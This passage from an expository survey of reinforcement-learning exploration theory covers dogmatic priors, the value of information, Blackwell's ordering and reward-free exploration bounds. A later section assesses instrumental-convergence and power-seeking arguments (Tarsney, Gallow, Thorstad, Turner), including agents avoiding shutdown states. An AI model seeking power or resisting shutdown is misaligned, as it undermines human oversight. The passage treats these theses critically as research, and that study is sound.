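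Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a universal prior can nevertheless stop an agent from exploring at all. Their construction works for any policy that a computer program could follow, such as eating at the canteen every day. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its discounted average reward per step, so eating a canteen lunch with a reward of 0.4 every day has a value of 0.4.

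Start with any universal prior, and let ξ be its mixture, the average of all computable environments weighted by their prior probabilities. Then define a punishing environment, ν. While the newcomer keeps eating at the canteen, ν produces exactly what ξ would produce. From the first day she eats anywhere else, ν gives her a reward of 0 forever. This environment is in the class that the prior covers, so a universal prior can give it a great deal of weight. Leike and Hutter choose a small positive number ε and form a new mixture:

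ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Every computable environment still has positive weight in ξ′, though much less than before, so the new prior is also universal. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.01, they are about 99% and 1%.

Bayes' rule changes the two weights only when ν and ξ give different probabilities to what the newcomer observes, and they give the same ones as long as she stays at the canteen. So after thirty years of lunches there, she still gives the punishing environment a probability of 99%.

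Now suppose that she considers the noodle bar. If she is in ν, she will get nothing from then on. If she is in ξ, she can get at most 1 per day. Trying the noodle bar is therefore worth at most

0 · 1/(1 + ε) + 1 · ε/(1 + ε) = ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε

Staying is worth the same under ν as under ξ, so under the new prior it is still worth what she originally expected from the canteen. If that value is more than ε, staying is the only Bayes-optimal action. With ε = 0.01, a canteen lunch worth 0.02 is enough to keep her there for life, even if lunch at the noodle bar would have been worth 1. When she first considered the noodle bar, a bad result would have spoiled one lunch. Under the new prior, she believes that one visit would probably spoil every later lunch too, and only a visit could show her that she is wrong.

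The same construction can make an agent get stuck on any option with a positive expected reward in a bandit problem. Leike and Hutter also describe a bit-predicting agent that sticks to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. An agent that cares only about the current step is immune, because the prospect of future losses cannot deter it.

### Why breadth is not enough

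Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. For prediction, this choice hardly matters, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. This is the usual defence of universal priors, but Leike and Hutter's construction rules out any such invariance theorem for AIXI. A predictor sees the next observation whatever it predicted, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and it can avoid the actions that would correct its prior.

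Allowing only machines that can easily simulate an ordinary one would exclude very few dogmatic priors. A machine with a dogmatic prior needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, which is about 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Requiring instead that the ordinary machine can easily simulate the allowed ones would exclude complicated dogmas more than simple ones, because the extra bits then include a description of the favoured policy. Leike and Hutter add that such a requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary machine.

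They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and the result does not show that a universal prior chosen in good faith would behave this way. An environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the first departure from the canteen is presumably about as simple as one that punishes that departure, so a prior that wasn't designed to favor either might give them similar weight. But this argument supports only a particular kind of universal prior. Giving every environment positive probability is not enough to rule out the behavior.

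Pareto optimality is a weaker standard than Bayes-optimality, and its definition does not require a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that over all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing, so the standard excludes no policy. Any challenger that earns more than the original policy in some environment must act differently from it after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action matches the original policy's, and 0 forever otherwise. The challenger earns less in that environment, so the original policy is still Pareto optimal.

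A similar result holds outside computer science. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) considers policymakers who must choose a treatment when even unlimited data would not settle which one is better. In this setting, no decision rule is dominated, however eccentric, so policymakers need another criterion to choose among rules.

### Exploring forever

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's difficulty to discounting. An agent that cares more about early rewards has to start using what it knows before it has learned much, so it keeps the biases of its prior. The remedy is to add exploration beyond what is optimal under the prior, with the aim of achieving asymptotic optimality. The strong form requires the agent's value to approach the best value still available to it in every computable environment. The weak form requires this only on average over time.

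*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes the main agents of this kind. One, BayesExp, explores in increasingly long bursts whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Another, Thompson sampling, picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, then picks again. A newcomer who used Thompson sampling with the dogmatic prior would pick something other than the punishing environment about once in a hundred times. Eventually a pick would send her to the noodle bar, where a single good lunch would refute the dogma.

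In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike proved that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the optimal policy. Thompson sampling still uses a prior, but the guarantee holds for any prior that gives every environment positive probability. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds random actions at a fixed rate to a variant of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions. The resulting guarantee replaces an earlier optimality proof that relied on unjustified assumptions. Because the agent never stops acting at random, it comes only within a margin of the optimum, and the margin depends on the rate of random actions.

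The guarantee offers limited reassurance because it compares the agent only with the best it can do from where it is now, so an agent that has fallen into a pit with no way out counts as acting optimally even if it gets almost no reward there.

Cohen and colleagues proved that this problem is serious. If the true environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense will try everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent has walked across a frozen lake only finitely many times. In some computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far, the next crossing would bring maximal reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it has to cross again, and the argument then repeats. The proof resembles the dogmatic prior in reverse, since it relies on a possible heaven after the next attempt rather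 than a possible hell after the first.

If each crossing carries a risk of at least 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 crossings is less than 1 in 20,000, and it approaches zero as the number of crossings grows. The exact conclusion is that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or becomes permanently unable to reach the states that would destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that could no longer harm itself would have lost most of its abilities. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

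A Bayes-optimal agent can stop investigating such a question before it knows the answer. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second action will always give 0, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action once, on the first step, is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action on step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 is about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should never try again. If the second action does give 1 from some step on, the agent will miss half the available reward from then on. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to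 decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk.

Much reinforcement learning theory avoids the conflict by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Under a similar assumption, Leike showed that Thompson sampling's regret, the total reward it loses compared with the optimal policy, grows more slowly than time. Worst-case guarantees, which need no prior over tasks, often require such an assumption too.

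Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. Exploring this way is safe if the mentor is safe, because the agent relies on the mentor's knowledge of what not to try.

### The prior implied by a policy

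Designers often build exploration methods without writing down a prior, but a theorem Wald proved in the 1940s implies that such a method will usually have one anyway. As *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the theorem, every undominated decision rule is either Bayes-optimal for some prior or a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. An exploration policy is a decision rule in this sense, where the unknown is the task and the penalty is lost reward.

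The newcomer's original choice between the canteen and the noodle bar has only two possible tasks. Here the canteen is worth 0.4 a day, her discount factor is 0.9, and p is again the probability that the bar is good.

| Policy | Total if the bar is good | Total if it is bad | Bayes-optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the bar | 4.0 | 4.0 | p is at most 1/16 |
| Try it on the first day | 10.0 | 3.6 | p is at least 1/16 |
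| Try it on the second day | 9.4 | 3.64 | p is exactly 1/16 |
| Try it twice before giving up | 10.0 | 3.24 | p is 1 |

The second policy dominates the last, because she learns nothing from a second bad lunch. The last policy is optimal only if she is certain that the bar is good. None of the other three dominates another, and each is optimal for some p between 0 and 1. A newcomer who never tries the bar is acting as if its chance of being good were at most 1 in 16, even if she has never thought about probabilities.

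*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) gives the geometric reason. Each policy is a point whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are its totals in the two tasks. If the agent may also choose between policies at random, the points fill a region without dents or holes, and the undominated policies lie on its upper right edge. At any point on this edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two tasks, and these weights are a prior for which the policy is optimal. Where the edge has a corner, many lines fit, so a policy can be optimal for a range of priors, as the first two in the table are.

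The theorem requires, roughly, that the set of possible tasks be compact (which excludes an unbounded range of possibilities), that performance vary smoothly enough from task to task, and that the region of achievable results include its own edge. These conditions hold for discounted problems with finitely many tasks, actions and observations. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that without compactness the Bayes-optimal rules are generally no longer enough, and that Wald had to add rules that are Bayes-optimal only approximately or in the limit. There may also be no undominated rule at all. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) scores predictors on their long-run average loss. Unless some predictor has a worst-case loss of zero, every predictor is dominated, because averaging it with another one lowers its loss in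 some cases without raising it in any.

An implied prior can also be absurd. For any policy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter's construction gives a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one, provided the agent has a finite lifetime. So being Bayes-optimal for some prior is not enough to recommend an exploration method. The designer can still check whether the implied prior is plausible, since a method that looks neutral may be sensible only if good noodle bars are much rarer, or much more common, than anyone believes.

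## Theorems on information that serves every reward

No policy is best for every task, but two theorems about information hold for every reward function. Good's theorem is that a free observation never lowers the reward an agent can expect. Blackwell's theorem identifies when one source of information is at least as useful as another to every agent. Together they determine how much of a general exploration drive can be justified without knowing the agent's reward function.

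### Good's theorem

If an agent maximises expected reward and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, making a free observation before choosing is never worse on average than choosing at once, whatever the reward function. I. J. Good showed this in 1967, as *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. The question arises because two bettors can both calculate correctly from what they know, even if one knows only that a horse will have the champion jockey and the other knows much more.

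The proof is short. Let P(k) be the probability that the observation has result k, and let U(j, k) be the expected reward of option j given that result. Choosing at once is worth

max over j of Σ P(k) · U(j, k)

and observing first is worth

Σ P(k) · [max over j of U(j, k)]

with both sums running over k. In the first expression the agent has to pick one option for all results, while in the second it can pick the best option for each. Since it could still pick the same option every time, the second expression cannot be smaller. It is larger unless a single option is best after every result that could occur.

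Suppose the newcomer has one lunch left in town. An excellent place is worth 1 to her, any other untried place is worth 0, and the canteen is worth 0.2. As before, an untried place has a 10% chance of being excellent, which rises to 31% if she sees a queue and falls to about 3% if she doesn't. Without looking, she should go to the canteen. If she can look at the untried place first without losing any reward, she should eat there when there is a queue and at the canteen otherwise. There is a queue 26% of the time, so her expected reward rises from 0.2 to 0.228. If the canteen were worth 0.4, she would go there with or without a queue, and looking would not raise her expected reward.

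*Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives a second way to derive the theorem. The highest expected reward the newcomer can get depends on her probability that the place is excellent. Plotted against that probability, it is flat at 0.2 until the probability reaches 20%, and then it rises. This curve is convex, meaning that it only bends upwards, and every decision problem has such a curve. An observation moves her probability up or down but leaves its average at 10%. Because the curve is convex, the highest reward she can expect after the observation is, on average, never lower than before it. The observation has value only if it can move her probability past a bend in the curve.

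Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Savage proved a version in 1954. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends the theorem to learning that gives the agent nothing definite to condition on, such as a sudden insight. This mainly requires the agent to trust the learning process, meaning that its present beliefs equal the average of the beliefs it expects to have afterwards.

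### When free information does harm

Skyrms points out that the theorem assumes the observation leaves the world unchanged. He illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The theorem also assumes that the agent trusts itself to update correctly and then choose the best option. A compulsive gambler who always picks the worst bet after studying the form would do better not to study it.

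Another limit is the effort of processing information. A report that takes an hour to read isn't cost-free information, even if it can be obtained for nothing. Similarly, Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that a longer menu of options takes more deliberation, so an agent can reasonably prefer a short one.

Other people may also react to what an agent knows. Suppose a colleague offers to swap a sealed lunchbox, equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing, for the newcomer's sandwich. She values the sandwich at 0.4 and he values it at 0.6, so a blind swap benefits both of them on average and gives her an expected reward of 0.5. If he sees her peek into the box, he will withdraw the offer, because she would now swap only when the box is good. She then keeps the sandwich, which is worth 0.1 less to her than the blind swap. If she peeked in secret, her expected reward would be 0.7. *Learning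 the Value of Value Learning* (2025) attributes failures in games to the loss of act-state independence, the assumption that an agent's actions do not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about.

Ambiguity aversion causes a different kind of failure. Some agents use a set of priors instead of a single one and judge each action by the prior under which it does worst, a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler formalised in 1989. Suppose the newcomer knows that the noodle bar is good today with probability 0.5, while the canteen is worth 0.4. A bakery next door is also good or bad, independently of the noodle bar, but she has no idea how often it is good, so her priors for that probability range from 0 to 1. A colleague offers to tell her whether the noodle bar and the bakery are both good or both bad today, or whether they differ.

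Before she hears the answer, the noodle bar is worth 0.5 under every prior, so she would go there. The answer makes the noodle bar's chance of being good equal to the bakery's if the two are alike, or to one minus the bakery's if they differ, and either could be 0. After either answer she judges the noodle bar worthless and goes to the canteen, so she would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid hearing it. With any single prior from her set, she would have no such reason to avoid the answer. She would also lose nothing by hearing it if she could commit in advance to ignoring it.

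Good's theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces a flawless predictor. The predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one back. If the agent is going to learn the prediction, it should expect to have been given none, because it will not hand one back once it knows. If it stays ignorant, it will hand one back, because doing so is evidence that it received the 100. Suppose the agent must give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant. If it plans by anticipating its own later choices, it will give them up, since it expects to end up with 9 paperclips instead of none. It would not need to give up the 90 if it could stick to its original plan.

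Of these exceptions, reactions from other people are common, but flawless predictors are not. In the bandit problems and decision processes described so far, the agent has one prior and no opponents, so the theorem holds for any observation that is actually free.

### Blackwell's ordering

Good's theorem compares an observation with no observation. An explorer more often has to choose between two sources of information, a problem that David Blackwell addressed in 1951 and 1953. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out, his theorem is that the following conditions are equivalent:

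1. The second source is a garbling of the first, which means that someone who had only the first source's reports could reproduce the second by adding random noise.
2. Every decision strategy that is achievable with the second source is also achievable with the first.
3. Every Bayesian agent, with any prior and any reward function, finds the first source at least as useful as the second.

Suppose one restaurant critic is right 90% of the time and another 70% of the time, whether the restaurant is good or bad. A reader of the first critic could reverse each verdict with probability 1/4 and be right 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 70% of the time. Since the reader could imitate the second critic in this way, the first must be at least as useful for every purpose. Good's theorem is the special case in which the second source carries no information, because a reader can imitate such a source by ignoring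 the first.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the less obvious converse with a geometric argument like the one behind Wald's theorem. If the first source cannot imitate the second, then the second can achieve some result outside the region of results achievable with the first. A plane separates that result from the region, and its slope gives a prior and a reward function for which the second source is strictly better.

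Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked, even when both address the same yes-or-no question. Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). Half of all good restaurants display a certificate, and no bad ones do. A critic is right 75% of the time. The newcomer has one lunch left and can either check for a certificate or read the critic, but not both.

| Value of the canteen | Expected reward with neither source | With the certificate | With the critic |
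|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

When the canteen is worth 0.8, she should leave it only if the restaurant is more than 80% likely to be good. A certificate guarantees that the restaurant is good, but a good verdict from the critic raises the chance only to 75%. When the canteen is poor, she would try the restaurant even without a certificate, so only the critic's bad verdict can change her choice. The certificate gives more information on average, about 0.31 bits compared with 0.19 for the critic, but it isn't more useful to her when the canteen is poor.

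Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, showed that when two sources can't be ranked, there need not be a least informative source among those at least as good as both. No ranking that holds for every reward goes further than Blackwell's ordering. The ordering compares only the information itself, so a lower-ranked source can still be the better choice if it takes fewer resources to obtain.

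### Two observations worth one bit each

Information and its value differ most when two sources concern different facts. Suppose the world consists of two independent fair coin tosses, and an agent may observe one of them before it has to make a guess. Either observation removes one bit of uncertainty, so an exploration bonus for information gain would be the same for both.

Suppose an agent can observe one of two independent fair bits. If it is paid 1 for correctly guessing the first bit, observing that bit raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1, while observing the second leaves it at 0.5. For an agent paid to guess the second bit, these values are reversed, so no rule that ignores the reward can pick the better observation for both agents. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) notes that, by Blackwell's theorem, if two reward functions strictly rank two sources in opposite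 orders, neither source can be a garbling of the other. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains that both the total amount of preserved information and how much of it is relevant matter for a decision.

Now suppose the agent learns which bit it is rewarded for only after the observation, and that this is the first bit with probability q. Observing the first bit is then worth q/2, and observing the second is worth (1 − q)/2. The agent should observe the first bit if q is above 0.5 and the second if q is below 0.5. With q = 0.8, the two observations are worth 0.4 and 0.1. The prior over rewards therefore determines which bit the agent should observe and how much reward it should be willing to give up to do so, which is never more than 0.5.

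A designer who does not want to specify q can have the agent observe one bit at random. This guarantees an average gain of 0.25 for either reward, which is the best guarantee available but only half of what an agent that knew its reward would gain. An agent that could observe both bits would be ready for either reward, but one of its two observations would be unnecessary. If the agent is instead rewarded for guessing whether the two bits are equal, neither observation has any value on its own.

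### The claim that most goals favour information

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists information among the aims that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed as instrumentally convergent. The weak version of this claim is that agents will accept relevant information when it is free, and the strong version is that they will give something up to get it, whatever their goals. Good's theorem supports the weak version, subject to the exceptions above, but the two-bit example refutes the strong one.

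Bostrom moves from what would help agents to what they are likely to pursue. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these into two theses and argues that the second is harder to establish, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one useful means. Gallow makes a similar distinction with the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many of Gallow's aims but which Gallow is not at all likely to attempt, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. The same applies to a fact that would be useful to know but would take ten years to discover.

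Tarsney gives the most direct defence of the weak claim. An agent's options can be described as a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). Free information never removes a lottery from the set, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney imagines an agent with a randomly generated utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The distribution over utility functions must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of possible functions, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.

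How much more likely depends on the distribution, and Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research. A small case can be worked out by hand. A fair coin has landed out of sight, and an agent must call heads or tails but may look first. There are four outcomes, one for each combination of face and call. Suppose that each outcome gets an independent random utility, spread evenly between 0 and 1. For half of all agents, the preferred call is the same whichever way the coin landed, so looking is useless to them. The other half gain from looking. If looking costs an amount c, up to 0.5, the share of agents that should pay is

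½ · (1 − 2c)⁴

which is 33% at a cost of 0.05, 20% at 0.1 and 3% at 0.25. At a cost of 0.5 nobody should pay. So every agent can accept the free look, but even a modest price deters most of them.

### Which distribution over goals

These percentages depend on the even spread of utilities. If each agent instead valued two of the four outcomes at 1 and the other two at 0, with every such pair equally likely, a third of the agents would gain 0.5 from looking. They would look even with a penalty of 0.4 for looking, which almost no agent in the first population would accept. If each agent valued only one outcome, no agent would gain anything from looking. Distributions arbitrarily close to either of these satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions.

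Tarsney proved that no ranking that covers every pair of options can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose under all the permitted distributions. In the proof, the agent chooses between two kinds of control over a lottery. With ten outcomes, it can either eliminate one outcome of its choice and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if the agent likes it and 0 otherwise. An agent that likes every outcome except one expects 1 from the first kind of control and 0.92 from the second, while an agent that likes only one outcome expects 0.11 and 0.25. Sources of information can differ in the same way, since some help an agent avoid the worst outcome and others help it find the best.

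Gallow starts from a different distribution and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In Gallow's model, an agent can care about everything that happens, including what it did and what it knew, so it may prefer not to know what the future holds. If the desirability of each complete course of events is random, independent and symmetric around the same average, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Gallow finds some biases, for example towards acts that leave more choices for later, but none towards cognitive enhancement or resources in general.

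Agents may still tend to seek information despite the result about pairs of acts, because more plans may begin with looking than without it. In the coin example, an agent that does not look has two possible plans, calling heads or calling tails. An agent that looks has four, since its call can depend on what it sees. Suppose agents may also care whether they looked, which makes eight outcomes, and the desirability of each outcome is drawn from the same normal distribution. Any plan that involves looking is then equally likely to be better or worse than any plan that does not, but the best plan involves looking for about 58% of agents. If agents could not care about looking itself, 75% would look, assuming that those who gain nothing from it decide by tossing a coin. In a reply to critics, Gallow asks them to state which distribution over desires they would use instead. The request is fair,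 because the word "most" has no definite meaning without a distribution.

Theorems by Turner and colleagues show that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines "most" by taking a reward function, reassigning its values to the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each action. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the game Pac-Man. If the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in only two of the six possible orders, so staying alive is best in the other four.

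These results provide little direct support for a claim about information. Turner and colleagues study optimal agents that fully observe their environment's state and have nothing to learn about its dynamics. They leave partly observable environments to future work. Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to agents that do not act optimally, if changing a parameter can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. In 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the first result. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because of its unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

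Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose a modeller replaces the single state in which an agent is shut down with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Similarly, in the coin example, giving agents that do not look a long list of pastimes would make most reward functions favour not looking. Thorstad also argues that the number of reassigned reward functions is little evidence of how likely an agent is to have one of them. For example, a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference, however many kinds of crime there are.

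This objection is less serious for an agent that doesn't know its future goals, such as a household robot that will take orders tomorrow. Its distribution over goals is part of its task prior, so before the orders arrive it can calculate the value of information. If the goal in the coin example will be drawn from the even spread of utilities, an agent that can look only before learning its goal should give up at most 0.05 in utility to look, which is the average gain across the goals it might receive.

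## Guarantees for exploring before the reward is known

In the two-bit example, an agent with time to observe both bits would have been ready for either reward. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) asked how much exploration an agent needs to be ready for every possible reward.

The protocol has two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an environment with unknown dynamics for a number of episodes, each with a fresh start and a fixed number of steps. It records where its actions lead but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. It receives a reward function and must use its records to compute a policy whose expected total reward is close to the best possible. The same records must be good enough for every reward function, including one that an adversary designs after reading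 them.

The company that sells a robot chef to customers with unknown wishes has roughly this problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes other cases. An engineer may want one robot arm to perform dozens of tasks without exploring again for each one, and a regulator may have to check a deployed system against several safety criteria using existing data. Jin and colleagues also consider designers who adjust a reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want.

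### Explore, estimate, plan

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions in each state and H the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and ε is the total reward per episode that the agent may lose compared with the best policy. A toy kitchen might have S = 100, A = 4 and H = 10. With ε = 0.1, the agent may lose 1% of the largest possible total, which is 10.

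An agent cannot learn much about states it can hardly ever reach, but Jin and colleagues showed that it does not need to, because such states add almost nothing to any policy's total reward. In the toy kitchen, their method can ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it at that step in more than one episode in 200,000. Ignoring all such states adds at most 0.05 to the error in a policy's estimated reward.

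For each state and each step, the agent defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward. Unless the agent can neglect the state, the resulting policies reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best policy could. When the agent arrives, it picks an action at random so that it tries them all.

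Once the agent has a set of policies for every state and step, it picks one of these policies at random for each new episode and records what happens. If some policy would reach a state and take a particular action there in 80% of episodes, that combination occurs in at least 1 in 10,000 of the recorded episodes.

To plan, the agent estimates each transition probability by counting how often an action led to each next state. It then treats these estimates as correct and computes the best policy for the reward it has been given, for example by working backwards from the last step. With enough records, the estimated total reward is accurate for every policy under every reward function. If the error is never more than 0.05, the estimate may be 0.05 too high for the policy the agent chooses and 0.05 too low for the policy that is really best, so the chosen policy earns at most 0.1 less than the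 best one.

### How many episodes it takes

Jin and colleagues' method needs on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, and later algorithms reduced the power of H from 5 to 3. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no algorithm can do better than this in the worst case. An agent that needs to be ready for fewer rewards can manage with less:

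| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Order of episodes needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| One, known from the start | SAH³/ε² |
| A list of M, fixed in advance | SAH³ · log M / ε², as long as log M is below S |
| Every reward function | S²AH³/ε² |

Preparing for every reward takes roughly S times as many episodes as preparing for one. In the toy kitchen, with 100 states, the two expressions come to 4 billion and 40 million. Both leave out constants and most logarithmic factors, so they don't predict actual episode counts. If the list's length M is at most polynomial in S, A and H, log M is also only a logarithmic factor, and preparing for the whole list takes about as many episodes as preparing for a single reward.

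Without a general method, the company would have to explore separately for each customer. With more than about 100 customers in the toy kitchen, this would take more episodes than exploring for every possible reward. Exploring once for a known list of customers would take even fewer episodes, since lengthening the list from a thousand rewards to a million only doubles log M.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call exploration reward-agnostic when it has to serve a limited list of rewards that the agent does not see while exploring, and reward-free when it has to serve any reward. They were the first to bring the reward-agnostic case down to SAH³/ε², but only for extremely small ε. Ridel and Cohen's bound covers a wider range of ε but has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε. In the toy kitchen this term is also 4 billion, so the bound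 guarantees the full hundredfold saving only when ε is well below 0.001.

*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removed the second term for an agent that sees the list. The agent builds one model of the dynamics for all the rewards and pursues one reward in each episode. It gradually shifts towards the rewards where its optimistic and cautious estimates differ most. It is unclear whether an agent that cannot see the list could do as well at moderate ε.

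### Why arbitrary rewards need more data

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely next states, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. Before the agent collected these data, someone chose 50 of the states and gave each a reward of 1. The true expected reward is 0.5, and the agent's estimate will be off by about 0.004 on average.

An adversary can instead see the data first and assign a reward of 1 to exactly those states that came up more often than their true probabilities imply. The agent then overestimates the expected reward by about 0.04, ten times as much. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of tries, so the agent needs a hundred times as many tries (the extra factor S) to bring the error back to 0.004.

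If a list of M rewards is fixed in advance, the adversary can only pick the reward on the list that the data happen to misrepresent most. A longer list gives more chances of a large error, but the probability of a large error in any one estimate falls exponentially with the number of tries, so the number of tries only has to grow with log M. Chen and Zhang show that the factor stops growing when log M reaches S, which for 100 states means a list of about 10⁴³ rewards. The agent doesn't need to know what is on the list, as long as nobody used the data to choose the rewards.

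Jin and colleagues constructed a difficult environment to prove that the extra factor is unavoidable. Known corridors branch like a tree and end in many junctions. At each junction, every action leads at random to one of many end states, with nearly equal probabilities. A reward function can make any one junction worth visiting and assign reward to any combination of end states. The agent therefore has to visit on the order of S junctions and learn on the order of S probabilities for every action at each one. Ridel and Cohen let the agent wait before it enters the tree and made the probabilities depend on when it arrives, which accounts for the third power of H.

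The environment is difficult because the agent cannot predict where its actions lead. If each action always had the same result in a given state, and the agent knew this, trying every action once in each state would prepare it for every reward. An ordinary kitchen is probably somewhere between these two extremes, so the worst-case ratio may greatly overstate how much extra exploration an agent needs there to prepare for every reward.

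### Which states to visit, and how often

Instead of training separately for every state and step, an agent can pursue a single goal that gives similar coverage. Let μ(s, a, h) be the probability that the exploring agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. Ridel and Cohen start from the goal of maximising

Σ log μ(s, a, h), summed over all states, actions and steps

The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a policy scores badly if it neglects anything it could reach. Let μ* be the probabilities under the best exploration policy, and μ′ those under any other policy. Shifting a little weight from the best policy to the other one cannot raise the sum. The slope of log μ is 1/μ, so this condition becomes

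Σ μ′(s, a, h) / μ*(s, a, h) ≤ SAH

In the toy kitchen, SAH is 4,000, so no policy can take a given action in a given state more than 4,000 times as often as the exploring agent does. The best policy for any later reward therefore cannot rely heavily on a state and action that are almost absent from the records.

The agent cannot compute this policy directly because it does not know the dynamics. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm instead gives it a reward of 1/(c + n) for taking an action, where n is the number of times it has already taken that action in the same state at the same step, and c is a constant. This exploration bonus provably leads to good coverage.

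Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar result by setting the real reward to zero in an existing algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. Their bound for learning a single task matches the bound for the original algorithm, which also pursues the reward. They suggest that pursuing the reward may not speed up learning, and may be needed only to limit losses during learning.

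A more familiar goal is to maximise the entropy of the states visited, which means spreading visits as evenly as possible. Jin and colleagues calculated that a number of episodes that grows with S⁵ would be enough for one published entropy algorithm, and added that a sharper analysis might lower the number. Their calculation uses the average of log μ over states, not entropy itself. Ridel and Cohen reject the entropy goal because, they write, Jin and colleagues showed that it requires this many episodes, which is a stronger claim than Jin and colleagues made.

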